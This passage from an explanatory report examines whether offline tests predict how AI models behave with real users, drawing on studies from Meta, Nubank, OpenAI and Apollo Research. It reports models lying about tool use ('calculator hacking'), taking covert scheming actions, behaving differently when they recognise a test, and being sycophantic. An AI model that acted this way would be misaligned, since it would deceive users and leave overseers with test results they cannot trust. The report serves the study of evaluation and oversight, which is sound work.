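Here $\kappa_S$ is the share of the variation in measured test results that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_Y$ is the same share for user outcomes. If $\kappa_S$ is 0.8, $\kappa_Y$ is 0.5 and the true $R^2$ is 0.6, the observed $R^2$ will be $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. A company could wrongly reject a useful test because its field trials were too small to measure user outcomes reliably.

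Schultzberg tried the method on 183 old experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Even after the correction for noise, $R^2$ was 0.023. Clarity is not what makes people click, so the result shows that a test of the wrong thing predicts poorly even when it is measured precisely. It is not evidence against well-chosen tests.

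Even with a good test, many changes would still need field trials. Schultzberg gives a hypothetical example with a true $R^2$ of 0.6, in which a company accepts at most a 10% risk of being wrong about the direction of an effect. Using the test alone, the company could launch 14% of changes and reject 6%. The other 80% would need a trial with users.

Automatic graders can make a real improvement look like a decline. Suppose a change raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%, but the grader passes only 87% of good answers from the new version, compared with 90% from the old one. If it also passes 5% of bad answers from both versions, the measured share of good answers falls by 0.25 points. Adding test items would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the grader's bias.

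### Meta's comparison with 27 experiments

The most detailed evidence that tests can predict real use comes from Meta. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts with the results of 27 randomised experiments on a chat assistant. Software scored each new version's replies to 4,832 fixed test cases for how likely they were to bring the user back within six hours. A formula then combined that score with other facts about the version, such as whether it belonged to a more or less capable tier of models than the one it might replace.

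The researchers kept the formula unchanged when they applied it to eight later experiments, which contained 113 comparisons between a new version and an existing one. They judged the forecasts by F1, which combines the share of predicted changes that were correct with the share of real changes that the formula predicted.

| Comparisons | F1, score alone | F1, full formula | Wrong direction, score alone | Wrong direction, full formula |
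|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 | 0 |
| 35 between tiers | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 | 0 |
| 78 within a tier | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |

The formula's high overall accuracy, 81.1%, depends heavily on comparisons between tiers, where the score alone nearly always gave the wrong direction and information about the tiers corrected it. A vendor's modest updates usually stay within a tier, where the formula was only moderately accurate and its lead over the score alone could be chance. On a shared set of 157 comparisons, the new method reached 72.4%, while the best of five other automatic evaluators in use at Meta reached 46.7%.

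Meta measured the outcome as engagement, meaning how much people used the assistant. The GPT-4o episode is a reason not to assume that a more engaging assistant is a better one. Li, Nath and colleagues recommend their method only for choosing which versions to try first, and still want a randomised experiment before a launch.

A field trial can also show a large success without showing that the test predicted it. Gupta, Moneda and Alcobaça (2026), researchers at the bank Nubank, report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that a customer-service agent they had refined with offline tests raised a customer-satisfaction score for card-delivery queries by 37 percentage points in A/B testing. That is a good reason to use the agent, but to learn whether offline tests can replace A/B tests, Nubank would need to compare the two sets of results for many changes, including some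 that did badly. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank also screens agents with simulated customers, each with a set problem and tone. These simulations need the same check, given how poorly simulated patients matched real ones.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can make a test resemble real use by building it from usage records. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, and had the new model write another. Automatic graders checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

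OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested whether replaying conversations could forecast how often a model would misbehave in real use. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, and tested the method retrospectively on earlier releases. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, and the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in seven.

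Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, a forecaster who copied last year's rates could also get a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the replays did not beat a forecast of "no change" overall. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, about what chance would give. But they were closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed substantially, which are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

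The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering should make the forecasts more accurate.

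Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method by replaying public conversations. When the researchers did this with conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from software that calls the model directly. The loan sorter works under all three conditions, so a bank can't apply OpenAI's error rates to it. The bank can still use the method, and more easily than OpenAI could, because the loan sorter uses no outside tools. Before accepting an update, the bank could run last month's roughly 1,700 files through the new version and compare the answers with what loan officers later found. This is close to what bank regulators call outcomes analysis, except that the new version has not yet made any decisions.

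Replays can't show how people will change their habits in response to a new model. OpenAI also considers the method unsuitable for misbehaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It affects the value of test results as evidence if the model then behaves better or worse than it would with a customer.

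Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of tests correctly, the measured rate will be 0.5%. If it misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, the rate in real use will be 4.75%, more than nine times as high. Repeating the test would not reveal the difference, because the measured rate would still be about 0.5%.

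Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of testing and oversight in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested, and for any reasoning about how people were overseeing it. The tests included some that OpenAI uses in its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

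| Source of the transcripts | Copy says "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (programming, from system cards) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

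Scheming here means secretly working towards goals that the developer or user would reject. The copy could distinguish almost every conventional test from real use, often by obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations were much like real ones on all three measures, which strongly supports building tests from records.

The three measures mean different things, though. The first shows what the model can recognise when asked, but not whether it was thinking about tests while it worked. The other two depend on the model writing its thoughts down, so they could miss awareness that never appears in the text. None of them alone shows that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

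A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, provides evidence that behaviour under test can carry over to real use. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to follow written principles against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding important information. On 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

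The models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of this and more when they were not, and could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. The 0.4% figure is therefore a sound measurement of how often o3 took covert actions in those tests, but the rate in real use could be higher by an unknown amount.

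Most of the loan sorter's mistakes have little to do with whether it detects a test. A model that overlooks a payslip in a blurred scan during a test will probably do the same in real use. Detection matters much more for behaviour the model can control, such as cheating or hiding a failure. A bank can easily reduce the risk of detection by testing with real files and the same prompt and format as in daily work.

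### What would settle the matter

The evidence so far comes mostly from companies that tested their own products and chose what to publish. As with rare failures, the best evidence would be forecasts that developers publish before a release and outsiders check afterwards. OpenAI came close with its forecasts for GPT-5.4, which it describes as pre-registered, but Williams and colleagues disclose that the forecasts use an improvement to the method made after the model's release.

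The predictions would have to be about changes and be more accurate than a forecast of no change. The predicted outcome would also have to be chosen carefully. If OpenAI had registered a prediction in April 2025 that users would like the new GPT-4o, it might well have come true, even though OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic.

One success would prove little. In Schultzberg's simulations, a company aimed for at most 5% of its launches to be harmful or useless. It missed that target 20% of the time when it learned its launch rule from 100 past changes, and 6% of the time when it learned the rule from 400. The changes should also be similar in kind. Schultzberg constructs an example in which a test has no predictive value within either of two groups of changes, yet combining the groups gives an $R^2$ of 0.81.

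Companies would also have to keep checking a test after they start to trust it. A company that launches every high-scoring change without a field trial stops learning whether high scores still lead to good results. Schultzberg proposes running field trials on a random share of those changes.

A single bank could hardly do this alone. Suppose updates typically change the loan sorter's true accuracy by about 1 percentage point in either direction, and the bank measures accuracy on 200 files in the month before an update and 200 in the month after. The standard error of the difference is 3 points, so $\kappa_Y$ is only 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Even a test that predicted every true change perfectly would have an $R^2$ of at most about 0.1.

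A vendor with 100 such customers could combine their samples to get 20,000 files a month. This would reduce the standard error to 0.3 points and raise $\kappa_Y$ to about 0.92. The banks would have to agree to share their results, and the vendor would have to publish them for each bank as well as in total, because an update that helps most banks might still harm one with unusual files.
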